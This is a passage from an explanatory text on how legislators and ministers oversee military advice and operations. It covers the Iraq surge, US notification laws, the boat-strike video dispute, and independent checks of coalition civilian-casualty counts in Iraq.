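Casey was careful enough to set up a "red cell" to criticise his own plans and to ask his staff whether the nature of the violence had changed. But events soon tested his approach in ways a civilian could see. Iraqi and coalition forces launched one operation to secure Baghdad in June and another in August. In late August an assessment board at his headquarters still considered the campaign plan valid. Violence rose by more than 43 per cent between the summer and October, and by early November the second operation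 had failed.

One plan's failure does not prove its rival will work. The August operation had itself sent about 11,500 more Iraqi and coalition troops to Baghdad, so a sceptic could count it as evidence against a surge. Hoffman and Crowther think it had too few troops and too many unreliable Iraqi units, and put more effort into clearing neighbourhoods than holding them. A president could follow this argument, but he would need experts to tell him whether it was correct.

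Bush's staff looked for experts who disagreed. In late spring they invited outside critics to Camp David, where Michael Vickers argued that the United States could win with fewer troops and Frederick Kagan argued for more. In the autumn the State Department, a group of colonels working for the Joint Chiefs, the incoming operational commander and the National Security Council (NSC) staff all reviewed the strategy. The NSC staff re-examined assumptions they had written into it and came to believe the opposite of some of them. Their change of mind is stronger evidence for a surge than another endorsement from people who had always wanted one.

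Disagreement did not always reach the president in full. The colonels set out three distinct choices: add troops, add advisers or leave. But the Joint Chiefs failed to present him with a clear alternative.

According to Roll Call's *An Insider Portrait of the Surge's Rogue Backers* (2009), Jack Keane, a retired general and former vice chief of staff of the army, led a handful of insiders who bypassed the Joint Chiefs and the commanders in Iraq to persuade President George W. Bush to back the surge. Back channels like this let a president hear options that the chain of command has not offered, but they also let him keep looking until he finds a general who agrees with him. If each of 20 retired generals independently has a 10 per cent chance of favouring a bad plan, the chance that at least one favours it is about 88 per cent. An overseer who hears that "a respected general" supports a plan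 should ask how many other generals the minister consulted.

Bush also narrowed the question himself. The White House made clear that it would not accept defeat and withdrawal, and in early December Bush told his staff that protecting the population was the US forces' first mission. Casey's proposal to send two extra brigades looked inadequate by that standard. Much of the decision was about aims, and Bush needed no military expertise to set them.

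Feaver (2011), in *The Right to Be Right*, uses the surge to test two views of the main danger in wartime. "Professional supremacists" think it is that civilians will ignore or micromanage the military. "Civilian supremacists", whose view is close to Cohen's unequal dialogue, think it is that officers will disagree with well-informed civilian direction and get their way. Feaver argues that the surge supports neither side. Simply deferring to his main commanders would have left Bush with no surge, and simply overruling them might have led them to revolt and destroy political support for it. He did better by combining the two approaches. On 13 December, for instance, he went to the Pentagon to win over the Joint Chiefs instead of just giving them orders (Washington Examiner, *How Bush Decided on the Surge*).

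The claim about deference is well supported, because Bush's main commanders did recommend against the surge, but the claim about a generals' revolt is a guess about something that never happened. Feaver also has an interest in defending the decision. Duck of Minerva's *Civ-Mil Relations in the 21st Century* points out that he served on Bush's NSC at the time, and Hoffman and Crowther name him as one of the officials who sought a review. That interest does not make him wrong, and the same job gave him knowledge of the decision.

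The fall in violence after the surge does not show how good the advice was either, because Sunni tribes had also begun to turn against al-Qaeda in Iraq. Hoffman and Crowther credit the two developments together. A minister who promoted every officer who had backed the surge would be judging them on a single case in which the surge was only one of two causes.

### One recommendation for Afghanistan

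In 2009, President Barack Obama ordered a review of the war in Afghanistan. General Stanley McChrystal, the commander there, and other senior officers mostly pressed for a large counterinsurgency campaign with many more troops. Brooks cites accounts in which they underplayed the political obstacles and would not consider options that might have served Obama's aim better.

Obama wanted to stop foreign terrorists from attacking the United States. Estimating how many troops a counterinsurgency needs takes specialist knowledge. But whether the United States needed a counterinsurgency to prevent terrorist attacks was partly a political question, and a civilian could see that a troop estimate would not answer it.

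Support from outside experts could make the recommendation look stronger than it was. Democracy Arsenal (2012), a blog critical of the war, claimed that think-tank experts helped write McChrystal's assessment and then publicly argued for its conclusions. If so, a reader who treated the assessment and the experts' articles as separate endorsements counted some of the same opinions twice. The experts' support may still have added some weight if they examined the general's reasoning and were free to reject it. The blog's opposition to the war is a reason to treat its account with caution, and its charge that officers bullied a young president needs independent evidence.

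McChrystal may have sincerely thought that smaller options would fail, and an honest adviser should not pretend otherwise. But he could have explained what each one would achieve and where he expected it to fail, so that Obama could decide whether a more modest result was enough.

### "Best military advice"

Recent chairmen of the Joint Chiefs have often described their job as giving "best military advice". James Golby and Mara Karlin argued in a 2018 article that the phrase is bad for the military and worse for civilians. Feaver and Kohn explain that officers use it to mean a professional judgment about the military side of a problem, based on good staff work and not on what the boss wants to hear. Giving such advice is a reasonable ambition, especially under a president who dislikes bad news.

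Civilians can hear the phrase "best military advice" as a threat. "Best" implies that only one answer is acceptable, and a president who rejects it may later read in a newspaper that he ignored the military's best advice. Feaver and Kohn ask which advice was "best" in 2006, when distinguished officers disagreed. They add that good military plans must account for the president's political situation, so an officer who leaves politics out to keep his advice purely military may give worse advice.

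Civilians like to decide late, in case circumstances change, while officers want one clear choice early because they need time to prepare. Officers who give a minister a single recommendation may therefore be following their usual way of working rather than trying to force the decision, but either way the minister has little to compare it with.

### When the public defers to generals

Politicians find it harder to reject military advice if voters think generals should decide. Polls have long found that Americans have great confidence in their military, but this does not necessarily mean they support civilian control, as Modern War Institute's *A Deferential, Partisan Public and the Future of Democratic Civil-Military Relations* notes. Krebs, Ralston and Rapport therefore asked directly about deference to the military in *No Right to Be Wrong*. They surveyed 1,921 Americans online in May and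 June 2019, matching the sample to census figures for age, gender, education, race and region.

The main survey questions concerned a president who disagrees with senior officers about a proposed mission. Nearly half of respondents said the president should approve a mission the officers supported, even if he thought it unwise. A majority would have let the officers veto a mission. Most scholars and officers, by contrast, accept that civilians have a right to be wrong.

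Survey answers about deferring to the military depended heavily on party. In 2019 Democrats were more deferential than Republicans, apparently because they distrusted President Trump and wanted officers to restrain him. In a 2013 survey, when Obama was president, Republicans were more deferential. So some of the apparent faith in military judgment comes from dislike of the president.

Poll results also depend on the question. A 2013 question gave Americans four views of a president's role in wartime, and only 18 per cent chose the view that he should basically follow the generals' advice. The largest group, 41 per cent, said he should manage the broad objectives and leave the details to the generals. But that question did not cover who should prevail when the president and the generals disagree.

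Officers seem less willing than civilians to let the military decide whether to use force. In a 1998–99 survey by the Triangle Institute for Security Studies, 44 per cent of civilians agreed that high-ranking officers should have the final say on this, but only 8 per cent of officers did. The officers were a convenience sample, so the 8 per cent may not represent the whole officer corps. According to War on the Rocks, researchers who put many of the same questions to 913 Americans in June 2021 found that public deference to the military had grown. Blagden, Krebs and Ralston found strikingly similar attitudes in Britain.

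People answered these surveys about hypothetical disagreements, and they might answer differently during a real war. Politicians still have reason to worry about appearing to defy the military. In *Bargaining with Military*, Payne (2023) uses the surge to study how civilian leaders try to avoid being penalized for this. One danger for oversight is that a minister may accept a recommendation because refusing it would be unpopular, then tell the legislature that she found the military case convincing.

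### Signs that nobody has tested the advice

An overseer who was not in the room can look for signs that nobody challenged a recommendation. Hoffman and Crowther judge a strategic review partly by whether participants share assessments that count against their preferred option and whether they are free to question assumptions. The signs below do not prove the advice is bad, since each can have an innocent explanation.

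| Sign | Innocent explanation | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| The paper lists three options, but nobody could seriously choose two of them | The alternatives really are hopeless | What is the strongest case that a separate team can make for one of them? |
| Every adviser gives the same estimate | The estimate is right | Where did each adviser get it? |
| Nobody has described what failure would look like | The enemy's reaction is hard to predict | What should we see within a month if the plan is working? |
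| Staff officers disagreed, but the minister sees a consensus | Discussion settled the disagreement | What did the earlier drafts recommend? |
| The recommendation appears in the press before the minister decides | Somebody outside the military leaked it | What could the commander achieve with half of what he wants? |

The minister with the air force has so far heard only one serious option from her commander. She asks him what would happen if he kept to ten analysts and 360 strikes a day. He replies that the war would last three weeks longer. The retired general thinks it would make no difference, because by the second week the air force would be bombing targets it had already destroyed. Records of the damage from earlier strikes would help her judge which of them is right, but the commander's staff hold them.

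## Obtaining information from the armed forces

The minister can order the commander's staff to send her their damage records. Legislators who want to review the campaign have no such authority and depend on laws that oblige the government to inform them, and on whatever pressure they can apply when it doesn't.

### Routine reports

Routine reports arrive on a fixed schedule whether or not anything has gone wrong, so legislators hear about activities they would not have thought to ask about. Section 484 of title 10 of the U.S. Code requires senior Pentagon officials to brief the armed services and appropriations committees of both houses of Congress every quarter on all offensive and significant defensive cyber operations of the previous quarter. The officials must cover each command separately, explain any new presidential directives, and leave a classified summary and an unclassified memorandum.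 Section 485 requires similar briefings on counterterrorism, irregular warfare and other sensitive activities. Until December 2024 the counterterrorism briefings were monthly.

These reports come late, and the people who write them choose how much information to combine. The commander in the example could truthfully report that checks took 25 minutes on an average day, above the minister's 20-minute minimum, even if they took 35 minutes on two days out of three and five minutes on the third.

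### Notice of particular operations

Other American laws require a separate notice for each operation of a certain kind.

| Law | What it covers | Who receives notice | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title 10, section 130f | Lethal or capture operations against specific individuals; operations in self-defence or in defence of foreign partners; rescues from hostile foreign forces | Defence committees | Within 48 hours after the operation |
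| Title 10, section 395 | Cyber operations against a country or foreign terrorist organisation outside publicly acknowledged hostilities, if they carry a medium or high risk of, for example, side effects or retaliation | Defence committees | Within 48 hours after the operation |
| Title 10, section 396 | Use as a weapon of a cyber capability that a military department has approved under international law | Defence committees | Within 48 hours after its use |
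| Title 50, section 3093 | Covert action, meaning activity to influence conditions abroad while hiding the US role | Intelligence committees | Normally before the action starts |

Congress has tightened section 130f since it passed the first version in 2013. It added the 48-hour limit in 2016, and in 2021 it removed an exemption for operations in Afghanistan, Syria and Iraq. But the 48 hours still start after the operation. When US forces captured President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela in January 2026, the Pentagon had two days under section 130f to send the committees written notice.

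Covert action has stricter rules. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* requires the president to sign a written finding that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. No agency may spend money on the action until there is a finding, and a finding cannot approve something that has already happened. In an emergency, the president may decide first and write the finding within 48 hours.

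The president normally reports the finding to both intelligence committees before the action begins. In extraordinary circumstances he may tell only the "Gang of Eight": the leaders of both parties in each house and the senior member of each party on each intelligence committee. He must give them his reasons in writing, and within 180 days he must either open the finding to the full committees or give reasons again. He can also act without prior notice, but he must then explain the delay and inform the committees "in a timely fashion," for which the law sets no number of days.

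### Operations that fall between the laws

A conventional air strike in an open war may not require its own notice. The compound at Minab was on the target list as a military facility, so the planners were apparently not targeting a specific individual. In that case, section 130f would cover the strike only if it counted as self-defence or the defence of a foreign partner. The War Powers Resolution of 1973, which these laws leave unchanged, applies to entering hostilities, not to each strike.

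A secret raid to sabotage an empty radar station could also go unreported at first. Section 3093 exempts "traditional" military activities without defining them, so the government might not treat the raid as covert action. If no individual was the target and nobody claimed self-defence, the defence committees might first hear of it in a quarterly briefing.

Oversight of secret cyber operations depends even more on how the government classifies them. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2018) explains that cyber tools used for covert action come under the rules for presidential findings, so the intelligence committees are told about them. But the U.S. Code's *Authorities concerning military cyber operations* treats clandestine military cyber operations as traditional military activity. These are reported to the defence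 committees instead, and may not need separate notice. An operation against a country that the United States is openly fighting falls outside section 395. If it also involves no approved cyber weapon, the quarterly briefing is the only reporting requirement left.

The Pentagon makes most of the judgments that determine whether Congress must be notified. Its planners estimate the side effects of a cyber operation and the chance of retaliation, and the defense secretary writes the procedures for complying with the law. None of the notification requirements depends on whether a weapon was autonomous, so legislators who want information specifically about autonomous weapons have to ask for it.

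### Ongoing operations in other democracies

In the October 2026 preprint *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, Malik, Nayak and colleagues asked which legislative bodies could lawfully learn that their government had authorised an autonomous cyber weapon. They scored six oversight bodies on five features: a legal right to classified material, power to compel evidence, closed sessions, public findings, and a remit that includes AI or cyber operations.

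Five of the six oversight bodies had legal access to information and closed sessions, and India's defence committee had neither. However, the laws granting access often exclude ongoing operations. The paper concludes that at most one of the six, the US congressional intelligence committees, could lawfully be told about a particular ongoing operation, and only if the government ran it as covert action. The table gives the paper's reading of the laws outside the United States and India. The paper also uses the law of Canada, which was not among the six, as a comparison.

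| Country and body | Limit on learning about a particular operation |
|---|---|
| UK, Intelligence and Security Committee | The committee and the prime minister must both be satisfied that the matter is not part of an ongoing operation |
| Australia, Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security | The committee may not review particular operations, whether past, present or proposed |
| France, parliamentary delegation for intelligence | The delegation may not see ongoing operations or the government's instructions about them |
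| Germany, Parliamentary Control Panel | The panel oversees the intelligence services but not the armed forces' cyber units, and the government may refuse some information |
| Canada, National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians | A minister may block review of an ongoing operation as injurious, but must give reasons and lift the block when the operation ends |

Malik and colleagues think governments required these exclusions before they would share secrets, so that legislators would not second-guess operations in progress. The British rule is a little looser than their summary suggests. The Justice and Security Act also lets the committee consider an operation that the prime minister refers to it, or information that the agencies volunteer, though the executive decides in both cases.

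The scores are the paper's own and were checked with a large language model. Three instances of the model, none of which had seen the paper, scored the same bodies on the five features and on a sixth question, whether the body may receive material on an ongoing or proposed operation. All three agreed on 30 of the 36 scores. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.82 overall but only 0.24 for the power to compel evidence. On the sixth question, all three answered yes for the United States, partly for Germany and no for the other four.

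This check is weaker than it looks because the three instances learned from the same text and could share a mistake. They also matched the authors' scores exactly in only 53 per cent of cells, though 94 per cent were within one step. The authors accept that the check does not replace a second human coder and that a specialist might read the German law differently.

The preprint also contains an error about the United States. It describes the quarterly briefing as the reporting regime for military cyber operations and contrasts this with the notice required within 48 hours of a strike on a named person. But the U.S. Code also requires notice of many cyber operations within 48 hours, under sections 395 and 396, which the preprint omits. The defence committees therefore learn about individual cyber operations much sooner than the preprint implies. This notice still comes afterwards, so the preprint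 is right that no law guarantees the committees notice before a military cyber operation begins.

### What defence committees and Germany's commissioner can see

Five of the six bodies oversee intelligence services, and the preprint deals only with cyber weapons, so its findings provide little evidence about who can ask about a bombing raid. Asking about raids is usually a defence committee's job, but Saideman and colleagues found that many members of such committees have no access to classified material.

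Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, gives the parliamentary defence committee unusual powers. The committee can act as a committee of inquiry, and must do so if a quarter of its members demand it. An opposition party with enough seats on it can therefore start an investigation that the government's supporters would prefer to avoid.

Germany's Parliamentary Commissioner for the Armed Forces can demand information and files from the defence ministry and visit any unit without warning. Soldiers can write to the commissioner without going through their superiors. The defence minister may withhold material for compelling reasons of secrecy, but must defend the refusal before the defence committee. The office mainly protects soldiers' rights and the principles of military leadership. A soldier might report a reckless order to the commissioner, but the ministry does not have to notify the office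 of each operation.

Article 35 of the French constitution requires the government to tell parliament about a military intervention abroad within three days of its start, and to state the intervention's aims. But the article covers the intervention as a whole, so parliament may learn that a campaign has begun without learning which weapons the forces are using.

### A proposed 72-hour notice

Malik and colleagues propose a new duty for offensive cyber operations that could affect civilian infrastructure and that use a system able to act without human approval of each attack. It would work as follows:

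1. Within 72 hours of authorising the deployment, the government notifies a legislative committee that has access to classified material.
2. The notice confirms that the government has established who deployed the system and who commanded the deployment, and that somebody assessed whether the expected harm was proportionate. It also gives the range of targets and the foreseeable side effects.
3. The committee can question the technical staff who carried out the internal review, in closed session.
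4. The committee publishes a summary with the secret parts removed.

The minister could postpone the committee's review during the operation, but would have to give reasons and allow the review once the operation ended. This provision comes from Canadian law. If the government failed to notify the committee, a separate duty to report would apply.

Most of the notice is only the government's word that it did its job. Interviews could give the committee some basis for independent judgment. An official can easily write that an assessment took place, but it is harder for several people to keep up a false story about who read what and which factors they weighed. The paper reports no known direct test of this idea in classified oversight. Interviewing staff is also a form of what McCubbins and Schwartz call "police patrol" oversight, which takes more resources and which they expect legislators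 to neglect. The hope is that the dated notice will alert the committee when interviews are needed.

Governments will object that the notice endangers secrets. Under the proposal, the notice would contain conclusions but not the underlying evidence, though a list of targets could be sensitive by itself. The proposal also exempts purely defensive tools, to avoid discouraging defensive AI. A government could exploit that exemption, since American law already describes operations in foreign networks as defending the country.

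The most serious weakness, the paper argues, is that a government could avoid the duty by never making the internal finding that triggers it. The paper therefore proposes tying the duty to the authorisation itself. Even then, a fast cyber attack could end well before the 72 hours were up, and a minister could postpone the review for years by treating a long campaign as one operation.

Their historical cases add little support. They say that no congressional committee heard about Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, before its use, but a secret briefing might leave no public trace. Their other two cases are a Russian attack and a Chinese one, and they concede that China has no body that could have received a notice.

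The United States could adopt much of the proposal by amending section 395. Congress would have to start the time limit at authorisation and cover autonomous systems whatever their estimated risk.

### Closed briefings

In a closed briefing, legislators can ask about classified details and follow up on an evasive answer. But they may have no record of it afterwards, and legislators and officials can disagree about whether the briefing took place. In November 2025 a Pentagon official told the Senate Armed Services Committee that lawmakers had received briefings about troop cuts in Romania. The Republican chairman, Roger Wicker, asked the official where he had got that information. Another Republican asked who had given the briefings and when, because he had not been invited, according to The Daily Beast's *Hegseth Humiliated as Senators Threaten to Clip His Wings*.

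For covert action, the law prevents disputes over who was informed and when by requiring the president to record which members of Congress received each finding and the date they received it. A committee could ask the Pentagon for a similar record of its briefings, including a list of the documents it showed.

### Compelled documents and testimony

A legislature with the power to compel can demand a particular document or witness instead of accepting what the ministry offers. Malik and colleagues score the British, American and Australian bodies as having this power, the French one as having it to a limited extent, and the German and Indian ones as lacking it. The model's three sets of answers agreed less on this feature than on any other.

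Such a power is useful only if it can be enforced. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* argues that Congress cannot legally force a disobedient executive to comply, so it has to use its control of funding, oversight and even impeachment. The article reports that the Trump administration has refused outright to follow some directions in the 2026 defence act, or has denied that Congress may limit its power. The majority on an American committee also normally controls subpoenas (legal demands for evidence), whereas a quarter of the German defence committee's members can start an inquiry.

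Officials who need something from the legislature may have to answer its questions even without a subpoena. In November 2026 Hung Cao, the acting navy secretary, needed senators' votes to keep the job permanently. He had acknowledged in a September letter that the crew of the carrier USS Abraham Lincoln had run short of food and hygiene products. At his confirmation hearing, Senator Mark Kelly asked about reports of similar shortages on other ships. One parent had told Kelly's office or colleagues that a child had lost more than 45 pounds in six months. KPBS's *Acting Navy Secretary hearing offers glimpse of military oversight targets* (2026) reports that Cao compared the complaints to his own children opening a full refrigerator and finding nothing they wanted. His answer did not establish how much food was on the ships, which a senator could learn from supply records. Kelly was able to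 question him about the shortages only because families had already reported them.

### Withheld money and the boat-strike videos

On 2 September 2025, US forces attacked a boat in the Caribbean that they said was carrying drugs. Two people survived, and a second strike killed them. The government released video of the first strike but not of the second. At a hearing the following April, Representative Bill Keating argued that the two videos revealed the same sources and methods, so protecting them could not explain why only one was released. He also pointed out that the Pentagon's law of war manual treats an order to kill shipwrecked people as illegal, according to Mediaite's *Dem Flays Trump War Chief Hegseth Over ‘War Crime’ Strikes*.

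Congress asked for the unedited video, which could show what the survivors were doing and how long they were in the water before the second strike. It also asked for the orders, because the video could not show what the crew had been told to do. Congressional sources told PBS's *What's in the massive spending bill giving the military more funding* that the Pentagon was choosing whether to show members the video and that members have clearance, so classification did not prevent the Pentagon from showing it to them.

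In December 2025 Congress used its annual defence bill to withhold a quarter of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel budget until he gave the armed services committees the unedited videos of the boat strikes and the orders for them. The bill also required him to brief lawmakers on the strikes (Bloomberg Government's *Defense Bill Mandates Hegseth Briefings on Drug-Boat Strikes* (2025)). The House passed it by 312 votes to 112 (Air Force Times' *House passes defense policy bill that pushes boat strike video release*). The Senate passed it a week later, with both parties supporting the condition (Michigan Public's *Senate passes $901 billion defense bill* (2025)).

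Hegseth showed footage of the September attack to members of the two armed services committees but refused to release it publicly, according to Military Times' *Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes into Iran school bombing* (2026). A viewing is less useful than a copy because legislators who watch a video once cannot give it to an outside expert or compare it frame by frame with the strike logs, and they may not know whether someone has edited it.

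By June 2026 lawmakers were still asking for the complete, unedited video of the first operation. Copp and Robertson report in *Senate targets Hegseth’s travel in standoff over apparent Iran school attack* that the condition had become law but that it was unclear how close Hegseth had come to the spending limit. The penalty's design may explain its weakness. A 25 per cent freeze does not affect a secretary who spends his travel money evenly through the year until nine months have passed, and it costs the armed forces nothing.

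The Republican-led Senate Armed Services Committee then voted 18 to 9 for a bill that would freeze 75 per cent of Hegseth's travel money. At the same rate of spending, he would run out after three months. The committee now wanted unedited video of every boat strike, and investigations into the Minab school strike and three strikes in Yemen. It also asked for information about the Pentagon's procedures for notifying Congress of sensitive operations. Section 130f already required the secretary to give the defence committees those procedures, so the request suggests that senators had doubts about how the Pentagon was applying them.

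The strikes continued, and by mid-June the military had disclosed 64 of them, with at least 191 people dead, according to Military Times. In May, the Pentagon's inspector general began reviewing whether the forces had followed the proper rules (Hindustan Times' *Why are senators threatening Pete Hegseth's budget?*).

A different dispute held up the tougher condition. In July Senate Democrats blocked the whole defence bill in protest at the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks. Defense Daily's *Kaine* reports that negotiators were still working on a final version in mid-November. Putting a demand for information into a bill that must eventually pass makes the demand harder to reject, but also means that any other dispute over the bill can delay it.

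On 9 November Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, introduced eight articles of impeachment against Hegseth that cited the boat strikes among other operations. His resolution alleged that the campaign had killed at least 243 people. The House blocked the articles the next day, according to IBTimes UK's *'It's Murder': Incoming Democrat Accuses Pete Hegseth of 'War Crimes'*. By mid-November there was still no public sign that the committees had received the full set of unedited videos.

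Democrats will control both houses from January 2027 and have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Adam Smith, who expects to chair the House Armed Services Committee, has called for greater scrutiny of operations abroad (Sampson, *Congressman calls for tougher Pentagon oversight in bid for committee chair*, 2026). As chair, he could issue subpoenas, but the Pentagon would still hold the videos of those operations.

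### Limits on contact with Congress and the press

Legislators also learn much from talking to officers and officials. In October 2025 US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered Pentagon staff to go through the department's central legislative affairs office before dealing with Congress in their official roles. A ministry has a fair reason for such a rule, since officials who contradict one another can mislead a committee. But the rule also lets the secretary's staff see what legislators are asking and decide who answers.

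The same month, the Pentagon introduced new conditions for press passes. Journalists risked losing their access if they sought information the department had not approved for release, even if it was unclassified. Most major news organisations refused the conditions and handed in their passes. The New York Times sued that December.

Either rule may have been revised or struck down since 2025, because the Pentagon can change such rules by memo and courts can overturn them. The effect on Congress may have lasted. In The New Republic's *Transcript* of a November 2026 interview, Smith says that "we don't hear a lot from inside the Pentagon". He does not attribute this to the contact rule, and fear of dismissal could also explain it.

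Reporters have still found sources, such as the officials who spoke to Bloomberg about the Minab strike. Anonymity protects these sources, but it means readers cannot tell how many of them had seen the records themselves.

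## Checking the military's account against independent evidence

Even if a committee obtains every log and video of a bombing campaign, all of that evidence comes from the military. Records kept honestly can still be wrong about who died, because aircraft film roofs and streets from above, often for only a few minutes. Outsiders have tested military accounts of civilian deaths more thoroughly than most other claims about war, and the results give overseers some idea of how far off official figures can be.

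### How a military counts deaths from the air

In *The Uncounted*, the journalists Khan and Gopal (2017) examined how the American-led coalition against Islamic State counted the civilians it killed in Iraq. After each strike, pilots and other officials studied the footage. If they saw signs of civilians, such as a car driving into the target area just before impact, the coalition reviewed the imagery and questioned the people on the mission. This process uncovered most of the deaths the coalition acknowledged.

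When a journalist or monitoring group made an allegation, the coalition did the following:

1. Officials searched the strike log for a coalition attack at that time and place, since the Iraqi air force was bombing too.
2. If they found one, they looked through drone footage, pilots' videos and internal records for signs of civilians. They checked social media and other public sources when they thought it worthwhile.
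3. They decided whether the allegation was credible, meaning that the strike had more likely than not killed civilians.
4. They published a one-sentence result in a monthly report.

The coalition rejected the vast majority of these outside allegations, usually because it had no record of a strike nearby or because the reported time and place were too vague. It did not routinely send investigators to the sites, citing problems of access and security.

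A strike on two neighbouring houses in Mosul in September 2015 shows what the method can miss. It killed the wife, daughter, brother and nephew of Basim Razzo, an account manager. The coalition posted a video of the strike and described the houses as a car-bomb factory. Khan and Gopal later obtained part of the internal investigation, which found that the coalition had received intelligence that the houses were an Islamic State command centre. The source had apparently confused them with a compound next door that the group had already abandoned.

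A drone had filmed the property for 95 minutes over three days. Analysts saw men opening a gate and no women or children outdoors, and took both as consistent with a headquarters. But most of the filming took place in fierce afternoon heat, in a city where women rarely went out for fear of the religious police. If, hypothetically, no women appeared in 90 per cent of such films of family homes and in all such films of headquarters, their absence should raise an analyst's confidence that the building was a headquarters from 50 per cent to only about 53 per cent.

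The coalition's own assessors found the allegation credible within six weeks of the strike. The coalition then left the deaths out of its public count, which a spokesman blamed on "an administrative oversight". It did not confirm the strike to the journalists until December 2016. Investigators then found no carelessness and judged the targeting process sound, but they could not review the drone footage because an equipment error had destroyed it.

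### What other evidence adds

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Strike logs and aircraft video | Whether and when the force attacked a place | People indoors, and strikes that nobody logged |
| Satellite images from before and after | Which buildings fell, and between which dates | Who was inside, and whose bomb it was |
| Site visits | Bomb fragments, weapons left by fighters, the distance to a military target | Anything that people have since removed |
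| Interviews | Names and ages of the dead, and which houses fighters used | Witnesses may be mistaken, frightened or hoping for compensation |
| Hospital and burial records | Dates, ages and injuries, often written down before any dispute began | People who never reached a hospital, and whose bomb it was |

An overseer needs several of these sources because each has different gaps. A hospital can confirm that a child died of shrapnel wounds on a certain night but not which air force dropped the bomb. The strike log may identify the air force without mentioning the child. Lieutenant General Jeffrey Harrigian, who commanded US air forces in the region, told Khan and Gopal that finding the truth would take both the view from the air and the accounts of people on the ground.

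### Visiting the sites in Iraq

Between April 2016 and June 2017, Khan and Gopal visited nearly 150 strike sites in northern Iraq, soon after Islamic State lost control of them. For a systematic count, they chose three areas: the centres of the towns of Shura and Qaiyara, and Aden, a crowded district of eastern Mosul. They visited the site of every air strike they could identify there from the period of Islamic State rule, 103 in all.

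At these sites they interviewed witnesses, dug for bomb fragments and compared satellite images from before and after. They excluded damage from ground fighting. They also mapped the neighbourhoods door to door, marking houses where Islamic State members had lived, and searched the wreckage for weapons, literature and fighters' remains. They checked every allegation with local administrators, security forces or health officials.

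To separate coalition strikes from Iraqi ones, they then sent the coordinates and likely dates to the American air base in Qatar, where analysts eventually agreed to compare all 103 sites with the coalition's log. The analysts found a logged coalition strike within 50 metres of 30 sites and classed these as probable coalition strikes. Six of the 30 strikes had killed a total of at least 21 civilians.

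The 50-metre limit probably excluded some coalition strikes. The analysts thought it unlikely that the coalition had hit Qaiyara's water plant, because the nearest logged strike was 600 metres away, but the coalition had uploaded a video of a direct hit on the plant. Another coalition video showed a strike on the town's main bridge, and that strike was also missing from the log. A spokesman said aircraft had hit several targets there within an hour, but only one of the strikes was in the log. When the journalists included every site within 600 metres of a logged strike, they counted 65 strikes, 15 of which had killed at least 54 civilians.

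About one strike in five killed a civilian, whichever limit was used. The coalition's data showed civilian deaths in 89 of more than 14,000 strikes in Iraq, or about one in 157.

| Number of strikes | Deadly strikes expected at 1 in 157 | Deadly strikes expected at 1 in 5 | Deadly strikes found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (for illustration) | 0.6 | 20 | – |
| 30 (within 50 metres) | 0.2 | 6 | 6 |
| 65 (within 600 metres) | 0.4 | 13 | 15 |

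At the official rate, more than half of random samples of 100 strikes would contain no deadly strike. The chance of finding six or more deadly strikes in a random sample of 30 would be less than one in ten million.

### How far the sample can be trusted

These calculations assume a random sample, which Khan and Gopal did not have. They studied three built-up places, where a bomb is more likely to hit a home than in open country. If a fifth of the coalition's strikes in Iraq hit places like these and killed civilians at the rate the journalists found, and no strike elsewhere killed a civilian, the rate for the whole campaign would be one in 25. On the same assumptions, the official rate could be right only if about 3 per cent of the strikes hit such places.

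The sample may also have made the campaign look safer than it was. It left out western Mosul, which may have had the most civilian deaths of the war, and all strikes after December 2016, when a rule change let more ground commanders call them in. The sample was also small. Even if the 30 strikes had been chosen at random, the true rate could be anywhere from about 8 to 39 per cent. Some of the strikes between 50 and 600 metres from a logged position may have been Iraqi rather than coalition strikes. The study is strong evidence that the coalition's count was far too low, but it cannot establish that one strike in five killed civilians across Iraq.

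In Qaiyara, the journalists tried to cover the whole town centre, so their findings there do not depend on sampling. They counted 40 air strikes, 13 of which killed 43 civilians. The coalition had acknowledged one civilian death in or near the town, and the Iraqi air force had acknowledged none. Together, the two forces had left out at least 42 deaths, regardless of which one carried out each strike.

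A minister with access to her air force's log could draw a better sample. Suppose her commander reports that one strike in 157 killed civilians, and she sends investigators to 100 strikes chosen at random. If his figure is right, the chance of finding three or more that killed civilians is less than 3 per cent, so finding three would give her good reason to doubt it. She should also send investigators to places where residents report bombing but the log records no strike, because a sample drawn from the log would miss sites like the Qaiyara bridge.

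### The coalition's reply

Two months before the study appeared, the coalition's former commander, Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, argued in *Foreign Policy* that outside reports of civilian casualties were vastly inflated. He wrote that his critics could not make assessments as detailed as the coalition's and often relied on scant information from questionable sources. This was a reasonable criticism of counts compiled from afar. Airwars, a London non-profit, for example, used news reports, social media and official statements to estimate that the coalition had killed up to 3,000 Iraqi civilians, about six times the official figure. The criticism is less convincing against people who had visited the sites and had the coalition's analysts check their coordinates.

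Coalition officials also said some deaths were hard to avoid because Islamic State fighters hid among civilians. Khan and Gopal found that this appeared to explain about a third of the deadly strikes. They could find no Islamic State target near about half of these strikes. A spokesman for US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, said the military was "pretty confident" that it did its best to limit such deaths. The coalition had not responded publicly to the study three weeks after publication, according to Airwars' *Counting the Uncounted* (2017).

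A civilian death does not by itself prove misconduct. The law of armed conflict allows attacks that kill civilians if the attackers do not target civilians or strike indiscriminately, and if the deaths are not excessive compared with the military advantage. An overseer can use an accurate count of civilian deaths to decide which strikes to investigate, but not to determine which were unlawful.

The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) notes that its 2021 evaluation found that US Central Command and its subordinate commands had followed their procedures for choosing and striking targets, but that their casualty reports might contain errors and omissions.

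### The drone strike in Kabul

On 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla. Three days earlier, a bombing at the airport had killed at least 182 people, including 13 US troops. The Pentagon said the drone had hit an Islamic State militant, and General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the attack a "righteous strike", according to CBS News' *Afghanistan drone strike the Pentagon previously described as "righteous"*.

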